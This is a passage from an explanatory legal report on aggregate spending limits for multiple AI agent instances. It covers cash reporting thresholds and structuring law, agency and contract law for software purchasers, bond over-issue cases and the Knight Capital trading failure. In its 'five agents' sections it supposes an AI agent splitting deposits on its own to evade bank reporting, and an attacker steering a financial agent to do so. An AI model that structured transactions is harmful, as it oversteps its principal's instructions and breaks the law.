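The threshold may soon rise. According to McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025), because of inflation, $10,000 today is worth what about $1,200 was worth in 1970. A Senate bill from October 2025 would raise the threshold to $30,000. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025) would do the same and adjust the threshold for inflation every five years. A House committee voted 30 to 24 for the House bill in January 2026, according to ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks. According to PYMNTS's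 *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was considering higher thresholds that account for how long a bank has known a customer. By then, none of these proposals had changed the $10,000 figure.

Near the Mexican border, the government has lowered the reporting threshold for some businesses. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, describes an order that makes certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, including check cashers and money transmitters, report cash transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000. A customer who split $4,500 into five payments of $900 at one of these businesses, to keep each below $1,000, would be structuring.

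### What a bank has to add up

Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All its US branches count as one bank. Deposits made at night or on a weekend count towards the next business day.

FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) applies this rule to two agents working in parallel. A customer gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of a money transmitter on the same day. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, but the company knows about both. FinCEN ruled that the company had to file a report because its agents are legally part of it and it knew the total. This was true whether the customer was sending the money to one recipient or two.

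A bank "knows" about transactions if an employee does or if its systems can add them up. FinCEN's *How should a financial institution complete a CTR* (1992) counts any existing system, automated or manual, that lets the bank total them. So a bank whose software totals each account's deposits can't excuse itself by saying that no teller noticed. But a 1987 notice in the archive of FINRA, which oversees US brokers, told them that the rule didn't require buying new systems to find multiple same-day transactions.

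Since 1989, the U.S. Treasury's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations Relating to Domestic Currency Transactions* (1989) has also required a bank's report on a courier's transaction to name the person the courier is acting for.

FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses with the same owner are independent, unless the facts show otherwise. In its example, two companies share an owner and an address and constantly mix their funds. On the same day, an employee of one deposits $6,000 and an employee of the other deposits $5,000. The bank should add the deposits together and report $11,000. If the companies operated separately, the bank should not combine the deposits.

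### The crime of structuring

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. 5324) makes it a crime to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" a reporting requirement, or to help someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

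Structuring covers more than the transactions a bank has to add up. Under the eCFR definition, a person can structure transactions alone or with others, at several banks and over several days, even if no bank receives more than $10,000 in a day. Suppose a customer deposits $9,000 at one bank on Monday and $9,000 at another on Tuesday. Neither bank has to file a report, but the customer has committed a crime if they split the deposits to avoid a report.

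The best-known case about that aim is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 playing blackjack at a Nevada casino, and a week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. When Ratzlaf learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought checks for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank.

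Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, but he argued that the government also had to prove he knew this was illegal. The Court agreed, five to four. At the time, a separate section set the penalty and applied it only to people who broke the law "willfully". The majority held that the trial judge had treated this word as if it added nothing.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". She gave the example of a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. In dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun argued that people who divide their cash to avoid a report clearly know that the law regulates cash, so they can't seriously claim they had no notice.

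Congress sided with the dissent that September by giving section 5324 its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. In practice, they still have to show that the defendant knew about those requirements, because a person can't intend to evade a requirement they don't know about.

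Purpose is sometimes easy to prove. In a case described in FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring*, a man handed a teller two stacks of $10,000. When the teller began to fill in a report, the man took $100 off each stack. Amounts alone are weaker evidence. FFIEC's *Structuring*, from the manual that US bank examiners use, warns against assuming that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring. The bank should first look at the customer's history and the nature of the transactions.

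### Many couriers for one principal

People who want to move a lot of cash often hire others to deposit it in small amounts. Investigators called these couriers "smurfs", after the cartoon characters, because so many of them hurried from bank to bank. They are the closest human parallel to several instances of an AI agent, since each handles only a small part and only the organiser needs to know the total.

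In a federal appeals case (Sixth Circuit, 2020), women made deposits for a drug cartel at several banks per trip and earned $200 for every $10,000 deposited. They sent photographs of the deposit slips to a man named Macias, who forwarded them to his cartel contact, so the cartel could add up deposits that no single bank could see in full. The firm with five purchasing agents has no such record of its own spending.

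In the Fifth Circuit case *United States v. Morales-Vasquez* (1990), customs inspectors at the border found $5,633 on Miguel Morales-Vasquez and $5,000 hidden on each of three companions. He admitted that all the money was his and that he had divided it to avoid the report that travellers must file when they take more than $10,000 out of the country. He argued that there was only one transaction because they were all in one truck. The court disagreed and counted each handover of $5,000 as a structured transaction.

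The same opinion discusses a 1979 case whose figures are ten times those of the running example. A bank executive lent a cocaine dealer $45,000 as five loans of $9,000. The parties signed all the papers at once, and the dealer received the cash in one lump sum. The court added up the loans and upheld the executive's conviction for failing to report them.

Some couriers don't know why they are making small deposits and so lack the purpose that the crime requires, but the organiser may still be guilty. KYC360's *Money laundering smurf banks large piles of dirty cash, claims innocence* describes how prosecutors proved what one courier knew. The courier's co-defendants testified that they knew to keep deposits below $10,000 so that tellers wouldn't ask questions. There was also evidence of an instruction not to act suspiciously.

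### Five agents with cash to deposit

Suppose the firm also owns five shops that take cash, and a separate instance of its AI agent manages the cash at each shop. On the same day, each instance books a courier to deposit $9,000 in the firm's bank account. The deposits total $45,000.

If the instances chose these deposits independently, because each shop had taken in $9,000, nobody committed a crime. The bank must still file a report, because its records show $45,000 going into one customer's account. If the firm had accounts at five banks and each received $9,000, none would have to file, because each bank has to add up only the transactions it can see.

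If a manager tells the instances to keep every deposit below $10,000 so that the bank won't report it, the manager has structured the deposits, whether they go to one bank or five. Even if the bank adds them up and files a report, the manager is guilty of an attempt. The manager is liable whether or not the instances understood the reason, just as an organiser is liable even if the couriers didn't know the purpose of their deposits.

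The manager's reason matters. If the manager gave the instruction because the firm's insurance covers only $10,000 per courier, and would have given it even if banks filed no reports, it isn't structuring. The firm would still be wise to keep a copy of the insurance policy as evidence of that reason.

Finally, suppose the manager asks only for quick deposits with little paperwork. One shop has $18,000 to deposit, and its instance calculates that depositing $9,000 at each of two banks would avoid a report. The manager neither asked for this nor knew about it. If both deposits had gone to the same bank that day, the bank would have had to report them. Whether anyone committed a crime depends on whether a court can attribute the purpose of avoiding the report to the software or the firm.

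### Whose purpose counts

No court appears to have decided a structuring case in which software chose the amounts by itself. The simplest answer is that software is a tool, so only its users' purposes count. The wording of the law supports this, because section 5324 applies to a "person", which the federal reporting regulations define as an individual, a company or another body that the law recognises as a legal personality. An AI agent is none of these. On this view, if the manager didn't want the deposits divided, nobody is guilty because nobody had the required purpose.

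The intent requirement protects a manager who is honestly surprised by what the agent did, but it also gives a less honest manager a reason to issue vague instructions and never read the agent's records.

Another answer is to treat the agent like an employee. US courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a clerk split the $18,000 to save time, the firm could be liable even if no director knew. Someone could reasonably argue that replacing the clerk with software shouldn't remove that liability.

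The clerk is a person with a purpose, which the law then attributes to the company, but with software a court would first have to decide that there was a purpose to attribute. Courts have, to some extent, combined what different people in a company know. LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A* summarises a 1987 decision about a customer who made 31 large cash withdrawals using several checks at a time, each for less than $10,000. The court held that a company can willfully break the reporting rules on the basis of its employees' collective knowledge. Similarly, if five instances each know about one deposit, the firm's records may contain the total. But if none of the instances means to avoid a report, combining what they know doesn't create that intention.

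A court could also define purpose by what explains the agent's choice. Under that definition, the instance divided the money to avoid the report if it would have made one deposit had there been no report to avoid. This is easier to test with software than with a person. An investigator could give the same agent the same task with the threshold at $30,000 and see whether it still split the $18,000. The investigator would need several runs because the agent's choices can vary, and couldn't simply rely on the agent's written explanation, which might not be the real reason. Even a clear result would show only what the software was responding to, not that anyone at the firm deserved punishment.

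The firm's behaviour after the deposits seems a better basis for blame. If the manager reads in the log that the agent is splitting deposits to avoid reports and lets it continue, a jury could fairly infer that the manager shares that aim. A manager who never looks is harder to convict, because a structuring conviction requires proof of purpose, and carelessness doesn't establish one. The 1987 decision also allowed a finding of willfulness based on a company's flagrant indifference to its legal duties, but that concerned a bank's own duty to report.

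The intent to evade may also come from an outsider, as in the test scenario where an attacker persuades a financial agent to split a remittance. The attacker is then the obvious person to prosecute, and the firm may be a victim.

### People with lawful money

Structuring is a crime even when the money comes from a legal source, and critics object that this catches people who have done little wrong. *Single Source of Funds Does Not Preclude Pattern of Illegal Activity* (2010) describes a woman named Peterson who ran chiropractic clinics in Virginia and kept more than $100,000 of their cash in a safe deposit box. She moved it to her bank account in deposits of $9,500 or a little less. Her husband at the time had urged her to do this because it would avoid paperwork and because large cash deposits by an Iranian-American might arouse suspicion. She pleaded guilty to structuring.

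According to *United States v. Peterson*, federal sentencing guidelines treat structuring as less serious if the money came from lawful activity and was for a lawful use, and if the defendant wasn't reckless about its source. But this reduction isn't available if the structuring was part of a pattern of unlawful activity. Peterson argued that her eleven deposits were one occasion, not a pattern. The court rejected this, so she couldn't get the reduction even though her money was lawful.

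The government could also seize structured money through civil forfeiture, which required no proof of willfulness even before the 1994 amendment. Under the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, the Internal Revenue Service can seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if someone structured it to conceal another crime. The Act didn't change the crime of structuring itself. A $30,000 reporting threshold would mean that fewer people with lawful cash had a report to avoid, but it wouldn't help a shopkeeper who divided $35,000 for the same reasons as Peterson.

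### Why a spending ceiling shouldn't depend on intent

Anti-structuring law needs a test of intent because people can go to prison for breaking it, and many people have innocent reasons for making several deposits. A firm can enforce its spending ceiling on the total alone, as banks do when they add up deposits, because the harm from a mistake is much smaller. If its software wrongly stops a $900 order for toner, the delivery is late.

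Like a ban on split purchases, an intent test would miss the overrun in the running example, because none of the five instances split anything. Adding up the purchases would catch both that overrun and an orchestrator that split an order on purpose.

The firm needs to improve on the bank's rule. A currency transaction report doesn't stop a deposit, and the bank can file it days later, so a firm that copied the rule would learn about the extra $1,500 after spending it. The firm also shouldn't rely only on the totals its existing systems already produce. It can attribute transactions more easily than a bank can, because it can give every instance a credential that identifies the firm as the principal, while a bank may have to work out whom a courier represents.

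That advantage disappears if the instances pay through separate providers that don't share records. Each bank that Ratzlaf visited saw a customer buying one check for less than $10,000. In the same way, five card issuers could each see one $900 purchase, and none would know that the firm had spent $4,500.

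## Whether the principal is bound by the combined commitments

The firm wanted to commit no more than $3,000, but it may find that its agents have already agreed to $900 contracts with five sellers. It probably can't get back under its limit by refusing two of the contracts. A seller who gets one ordinary order from a firm's purchasing agent can usually rely on it, even if the order breaks a limit the seller had no way of knowing about.

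The answer is less clear if the sellers could have known about the ceiling. Someone may then have to decide which two contracts to treat as exceeding it.

### Authority to bind the firm

US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to act. Suppose the firm told each instance only about that instance's own $1,000 cap. Each $900 purchase was then within the instance's actual authority. The $3,000 ceiling appeared only in a budget that no instance read, so it didn't limit what any of them could do in the firm's name.

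If the firm told the instances about both limits, each instance's actual authority depends on what it could see. Actual authority ends when an agent should realise that the principal would no longer agree to the purchase. An instance that can see that $2,700 of the $3,000 is already committed therefore has no actual authority to commit another $900. An instance that can't see the total might reasonably assume that enough money is left, although a careful buyer who knew that four others were spending from the same $3,000 might ask first.

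Sellers seldom need to settle that point, because they can rely on apparent authority. A principal creates apparent authority when its own conduct leads someone to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it. The firm does this if it opens an account with a supplier, gives an instance the login, and pays for the instance's orders every week. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law, applies the idea to a chatbot that gave a customer an invalid discount code. The chatbot's scripts set its actual authority, but its apparent authority depends on what the business led customers to believe.

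Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the firm reaches its ceiling at noon and withdraws its instances' permission to buy, sellers who haven't heard about the withdrawal may still be able to enforce orders the instances place that afternoon.

Estoppel covers some cases where the principal never presented the buyer as its agent. Suppose an orchestrator starts a sub-agent without the firm's knowledge, and the sub-agent orders goods in the firm's name. If the firm then notices that a supplier is relying on these orders and doesn't correct the mistake, it may be liable for the supplier's losses.

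A principal can also approve a purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* defines ratification as having the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a conscious decision by a principal who knows all the relevant facts. Automatic payment of five invoices by software probably wouldn't meet that standard, but a manager's decision to keep all the goods after seeing the $4,500 total probably would.

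### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Legal agency is a relationship between two persons, and the agent has to consent to it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. But the commentary describes the position "at present", which leaves room for a different rule as the technology changes. Kolt cites some scholars who argue that the law should treat a computer like a human agent if a business uses it like one, and others who think this would complicate the law for no benefit.

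Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly because software can't consent to a relationship and isn't deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. They still use agency law to identify the problems that designers need to solve. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will ask whether the company that deployed the agent authorised its conduct, much as they would for an employee.

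For an ordinary seller, it rarely matters which approach a court takes. The agent's order is the firm's own if the court treats the agent as a tool, and apparent authority leads to the same result if the court reasons by analogy with an employee. The results can differ when the seller knew about a limit, because a principal is generally not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual and apparent authority. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that the analogy stops being useful when an AI system acts beyond its user's control, which is when the hardest questions of liability arise.

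The analogy is also imperfect because a human agent who exceeds their authority can become personally liable for the deal. A seller who can't hold the principal to the deal may therefore still be able to sue the agent. An AI agent has no money of its own and can't be a defendant, so courts have some reason to be more reluctant to release a firm from its software's contracts than from an employee's.

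### Contracts that software makes

Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which predates AI agents by decades. Its section 14, as it appears in the Minnesota Statutes (2025), allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what the agents did. So the firm can't reject the five contracts merely because nobody at the firm read them. But section 14 doesn't deal with the limits of an agent's authority, and other law determines the terms of the contract.

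Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses whether a user must pay when a buying agent badly fills a gap in its instructions, and cites UETA's provisions on errors. These provisions mainly protect an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software, such as ordering 100 mugs instead of 10. They are less useful to a firm whose own software made purchases that its settings allowed.

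UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on international trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024. The model law takes effect only where a legislature enacts it. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own. Unless the parties agree on another procedure, the law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the running example, all of these factors point to the firm.

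Under an exception in an optional article, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The firm would struggle to show that it couldn't have expected the spending, because it gave five instances $1,000 each and could have worked out that they might spend up to $5,000. The exception also applies to individual actions, not their total, and none of the $900 orders was surprising by itself.

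In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price after a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, which had profited from them, sued. The majority held that the contracts stood. They looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, and the programmer hadn't known that anyone would trade at those prices by mistake.

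In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a much smaller case in British Columbia, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal made the airline pay compensation for misleading the passenger, and didn't need to find that the chatbot had made a contract. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* explains that both Quoine and Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that the software was more than a tool. Quoine wanted the court to attribute the program's knowledge to its user, while Air Canada wanted to avoid responsibility for its chatbot.

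Neither case involved several programs that together exceeded a limit, and no reported decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have dealt with one.

Firms that trade with each other regularly can settle this question in their contracts instead of waiting for a court. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses they could use, though the European Law Institute (ELI) has not yet approved them. Under one option, a firm isn't bound by an "unexpected outcome", such as an action that departs from the settings the firm chose. Every purchase in the running example stayed within the $1,000 cap, so this option wouldn't help the firm unless it had also made the shared ceiling one of its settings. Another option requires the firm to object promptly or accept the purchase, which would stop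 it from waiting to see which purchases turned out well.

### Five contracts and room for three

Suppose the sellers had enough warning about the ceiling that a court might release the firm from part of the $4,500. Three contracts total $2,700 and fit under the ceiling, but adding a fourth would exceed it. If the instances concluded all five at the same moment, there are ten ways to choose which three to enforce, and nothing about the contracts favours one choice over another.

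American courts faced a similar problem when local governments issued more bonds than the law allowed. In *Daviess County v. Dickinson* (1886), a Kentucky county had authority to issue $250,000 of bonds to pay for railroad stock. Its officials signed $320,450 of them and delivered them in batches over several months. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the bonds delivered first were valid, up to the limit, and that the rest were void, even if the buyers had paid without knowing about the excess.

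The order of delivery can't always determine which commitments fall within a limit. The county had delivered $227,950 of bonds before the last batch of $92,500. Only part of that batch could fit under the limit, but the county delivered all of it on the same day.

The Texas Supreme Court's *City of Laredo v. Looney* (1916) gives a rule for bonds delivered at the same time. Laredo had issued $75,000 of street and building bonds at once, when it could lawfully have issued only about $36,000. The court held that no bond had priority over another, so the valid amount had to be divided equally among them, making a little under half of each bond valid. By the time of the case, the city had paid off $42,000 and wanted to replace $31,000 of the remaining bonds with new ones. It argued that it could do so because $31,000 was below the original limit. The court rejected this argument because each remaining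 bond was still partly invalid.

Courts have not all followed these rules. Page, in *Validity Of Debt Which Causes Excess Over Limit*, part of a treatise on contracts, notes that some held an excessive bond issue entirely void. Others enforced debts up to the limit, including a contract to build a schoolhouse. Applied to the firm, the possible rules give very different results:

| Rule | The firm owes | The sellers lose |
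|---|---|---|
| All five contracts bind the firm | $4,500 | Nothing |
| The latest two fail | $2,700 | $1,800 in sales, shared by two sellers |
| All five fail | Nothing | $4,500 in sales |
| The sellers share the excess | $3,000 | $300 each |

A court that followed the schoolhouse case could also enforce $300 of the fourth contract, which would use up the ceiling exactly.

Ranking the contracts by timestamp requires someone to choose which clock and which event to use, so it is less objective than it sounds. The sellers' clocks may differ by more than the time between orders, and an order that an instance sends first may arrive last. A seller accepting an order would also have no way of knowing whether it was third or fourth in line.

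If all five contracts failed, the firm could escape valid contracts by making more of them. For example, a firm that regretted three purchases could have two more instances buy something at the same moment. Desai and Riedl warn that if principals could keep profitable contracts and disown bad ones, sellers would stop relying on agents.

Sharing the loss works for bonds because money is easy to divide. A courier booking or a software licence is harder to divide, and five sellers would have to find each other and argue about $300 each. Alternatively, the firm could be allowed to ratify the three purchases it wants to keep. This would be quick, but the firm would choose the best bargains, so a court or contract that allowed it should at least impose a short deadline.

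It seems best to hold the firm to all five contracts unless the sellers had a practical way to discover the problem. The firm's actual loss is usually less than the $1,500 excess because it may be able to use, return or resell the goods. If the firm cancels an order, a seller who can resell $900 of toner for $850 can normally claim about $50 plus expenses. For sums this small, a predictable rule is more useful than one that divides the loss perfectly.

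The bond cases also had a justification that a private ceiling lacks. Debt limits protected taxpayers from officials who might borrow too much, and lenders could read the law that set the limits. A firm can set its own ceiling at any level, change it at any time, and never disclose it.

### What the sellers knew

A secret ceiling gives the firm no defence against a seller who reasonably believed the agent had authority. This remains true if the instances buy without mentioning the firm, because under the Restatement an undisclosed principal can't rely on instructions that give its agent less authority than a seller would reasonably expect. The firm is best placed to prevent the loss because it knows how many instances it is running and can have software check the total before each order.

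Now suppose the mandate that each agent shows to its seller states that the firm's agents may spend $3,000 between them that day. How much a mandate discloses depends on the payment protocol. A seller with a $900 order then knows the ceiling but not what the other agents have bought. Since $900 is well below $3,000, the seller can reasonably accept the order, and the firm probably still has to honour all five contracts. The disclosure would protect the firm against a single order for $3,500, because the seller could see that it was too large.

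The sellers' position is weaker if they could have looked up the total in a ledger. Daviess County recorded its bonds in a register that anyone could inspect, and buyers who hadn't checked it lost their claims on the amount over the limit.

Letters of credit are a closer precedent. A letter of credit is a promise, usually from a bank, to pay a seller who presents the right documents. The seller may draw on the same letter several times, so the draws could exceed the amount promised. The Florida Statutes' *"Notation credit"; exhaustion of credit* (1998) dealt with this by recognising letters that required anyone who paid the seller or bought one of its payment demands to write the amount on the letter. Someone who didn't make the note had no right to payment from the issuer. If the letter didn't require notes and two people bought competing demands in good faith, the first buyer had priority.

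A firm could adapt this by stating in its mandate that an order is valid only if the seller first records it in the firm's ledger. A seller who ignored that condition would have a weak claim and would be best placed to prevent the loss, since a lookup takes a fraction of a second. Desai and Riedl point out that sellers' software already exchanges information with buyers' software in fixed formats, which they think could make checks on an AI agent's authority more reliable than checks on a person's.

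A lookup alone leaves a race condition, because five sellers who query the ledger at the same moment all see $3,000 available. The firm should pay for all five orders, because the sellers did what it asked and its own ledger showed them a misleading balance.

One seller might also receive all five orders. If that seller knows about the ceiling, it can add up the orders and can't reasonably believe that the firm authorised the full $4,500. If the orders are identical, the seller can cancel any two to stay within the ceiling. If they differ, it can ask the firm which to cancel before shipping anything. The seller can therefore prevent the loss about as easily as the firm can.

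If the ceiling is secret, five orders from one customer within a minute would look unusual to the seller but not necessarily mistaken, because a firm with five offices might need five deliveries. Five identical orders to the same address are more suspicious. In many legal systems, a seller who knows that a buyer is making a serious mistake can't take advantage of it. But if the seller's software accepted the orders without human involvement, it isn't obvious that anyone knew. A court that followed *Quoine* would consider what the programmer knew, and the programmer may have written the code years earlier and never heard of the firm. This would reward sellers who don't check for duplicates. Under UNCITRAL's optional exception, what the seller should have known also matters, although the firm would still have to show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the orders.

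### Payments that have already gone through

Whether the firm owes a seller is a separate question from whether its bank must refund a payment. The US Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The firm gave its instances the card details and receives the toner, so it owes the card issuer the full $4,500.

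The result is similar when an individual lets an AI agent pay from a bank account. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, protects customers against unauthorised transfers. It doesn't normally protect a customer who gives someone a card or login if that person spends more than the customer allowed. The customer bears the loss until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Regulators wrote the rule with people in mind, but the customer would still bear the loss if a court treated the agent as the customer's own tool. The result may differ if a stranger takes control of the agent.

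Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. For wire transfers and similar payments, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code generally lets a bank charge a business for a payment if agency law binds the business to it. The bank can usually also charge for a payment it verified in good faith using an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure, but only if it followed any written instruction from the business restricting payments. The bank doesn't have to follow an instruction that came too late or conflicted with its agreement with the business.

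The firm could instruct its bank in writing to send no more than $3,000 a day for all its agents together. If the bank then sent five payments of $900, it might have to refund the last two, although it could argue that the agents had actual authority from the firm. The order of the payments is easier to establish than the order of the contracts, because a bank usually records payments one at a time. This is one of the few arrangements that could shift part of the loss to a bank, and it works only if all the payments go through that bank.

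If the contracts were binding, the firm would still owe the price of the toner after a refund, either to the sellers or to the bank that had paid them on its behalf. Similarly, winning a dispute over a card payment doesn't cancel the buyer's contract. If an agent paid from a cryptocurrency wallet, there would usually be no bank that could reverse the payment, so the firm would have to ask the sellers for its money back.

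### Claims against the agent's provider

The firm may want the company that supplied the agent to cover the loss. UNCITRAL's model law doesn't affect such a claim, which depends mainly on the contract between the firm and the provider. Desai and Riedl expect providers to use terms like those for other software, which disclaim perfect operation. Many software contracts also limit damages, often to the fees the customer has paid.

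Even without those terms, the firm in the running example would have a weak case against the provider, because the product did what the firm configured it to do. The firm set a $1,000 cap for each instance and chose to run five, and every instance obeyed its cap.

The firm would have a better claim if the provider had sold it a $3,000 limit for the whole account and the limit failed when several instances bought at once. The same is true if the provider's software had started extra instances without the firm's permission, or had repeated orders after losing a confirmation. The provider is best placed to prevent these losses because it can see the code and correct it for every customer. A firm that depends on a combined limit should therefore get the provider to promise, before the agents start buying, that the limit covers all instances running at the same time. It should also make sure it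 can obtain the logs, because without them it may be unable to prove why the limit failed.

The firm might also have a claim against the employee who started the instances. Under the Restatement, a human agent must stay within their actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. An employee who knew about the $3,000 ceiling and gave five instances $1,000 each may have broken that duty, although few firms would sue an employee over the cost of surplus toner.

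## Firm-wide credit and position limits in automated trading

If a firm probably can't recover its losses from sellers, its bank or its software provider, it has to stop excess orders before they go out. Stock trading firms faced this problem early because they run many automated programs at once, all trading with the same capital.

The programs are also very fast. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for about 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only about $6,000, so a limit on order size would be unlikely to stop it. But if nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth about $720 million.

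### A check before every order

Only member firms can trade directly on a US stock exchange. Other investors trade through a member broker, using its identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for every order that carries it. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to an exchange without checking them, which the industry called naked access. These brokers could be responsible for trades they didn't know about.

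The SEC ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. A broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for trading on its own account. Its systems must reject any order that would exceed a threshold. The thresholds apply "in the aggregate", so a customer with ten trading programs doesn't get ten times as much credit. The broker must also block orders that look like errors because their price or size is implausible or they seem to repeat an earlier order.

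Suppose a hedge fund has a $5 million credit threshold. Its programs have bought $3.2 million of shares today and have another $1.5 million of orders waiting at exchanges. One program sends an order for $400,000. The broker's system confirms that the fund may trade those shares, compares the price and size with the market, and checks for duplicates. It then calculates that the order would bring the fund's exposure to $5.1 million, so it rejects the order. A $200,000 order would have brought the total to $4.9 million, and the system would have sent it to the exchange. The broker's surveillance staff would have received a report as soon as the trade went through.

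The system counts waiting orders because they may all turn into purchases. One commenter on the rule wanted brokers to count only completed trades, but the broker in the example would then have counted $3.2 million and accepted the $400,000 order. The SEC required brokers to count orders when they enter the market. It let brokers count waiting orders at less than their full value, because some trading strategies involve cancelling most orders, but a broker that does this must keep checking that its estimates are accurate. A purchasing firm would have little reason to use such a discount, since sellers accept most ordinary orders.

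In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff reject the idea that a broker could let an excessive order through and cancel it immediately, because the exchange might fill the order first. They allow a broker to raise a threshold after a customer reaches it, if the broker decides the increase is appropriate and records its reasons.

The SEC has proposed only minor changes to the rule since then. In June 2026, it proposed repealing a separate rule that makes brokers and exchanges route orders to the venue with the best quoted price, according to The TRADE's *SEC eyes market structure shake-up with key Regulation NMS amendments* (2026). The market access rule refers to the rule being repealed, so the proposal includes conforming amendments, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) explains. The proposal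 would keep the market access rule's aggregate thresholds.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its order router. The market access rule had taken effect about a year earlier. The SEC describes the incident in its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

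The router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. One of its features, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

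In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that had previously turned on Power Peg. When orders with this setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Because the count no longer reached Power Peg, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled but didn't pass this on to the router.

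The faulty code processed only 212 parent orders, but in about 45 minutes it turned them into millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

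The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have helped little. Knight needed a limit on the total that could stop the router, but didn't have one. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected this limit to any automatic control on its overall exposure. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened, didn't display limits or send alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell why, because the account held positions from several sources.

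The unwanted positions grew by nearly $150 million a minute on average, so the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. A firm-wide limit would have been much higher, but at that rate even one of $500 million would have stopped the router in under four minutes.

Knight, like the purchasing firm in the running example, had set a limit without connecting it to the software that placed orders. But the case isn't evidence that working programs overspend together, because Knight's router was broken, while the firm's five purchasing agents worked as intended.

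Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't review its controls more broadly. After the 2012 failure, it paid $12 million to settle SEC charges in the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Three strategies and one limit

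A firm can enforce a shared limit by dividing it in advance or by sending every order through one central gateway. Suppose a trading firm has a $3 million limit and three strategies, A, B and C. It could give each strategy a fixed sub-limit of $1 million, or it could have a gateway check each order against the full $3 million. On one morning, the two methods give these results:

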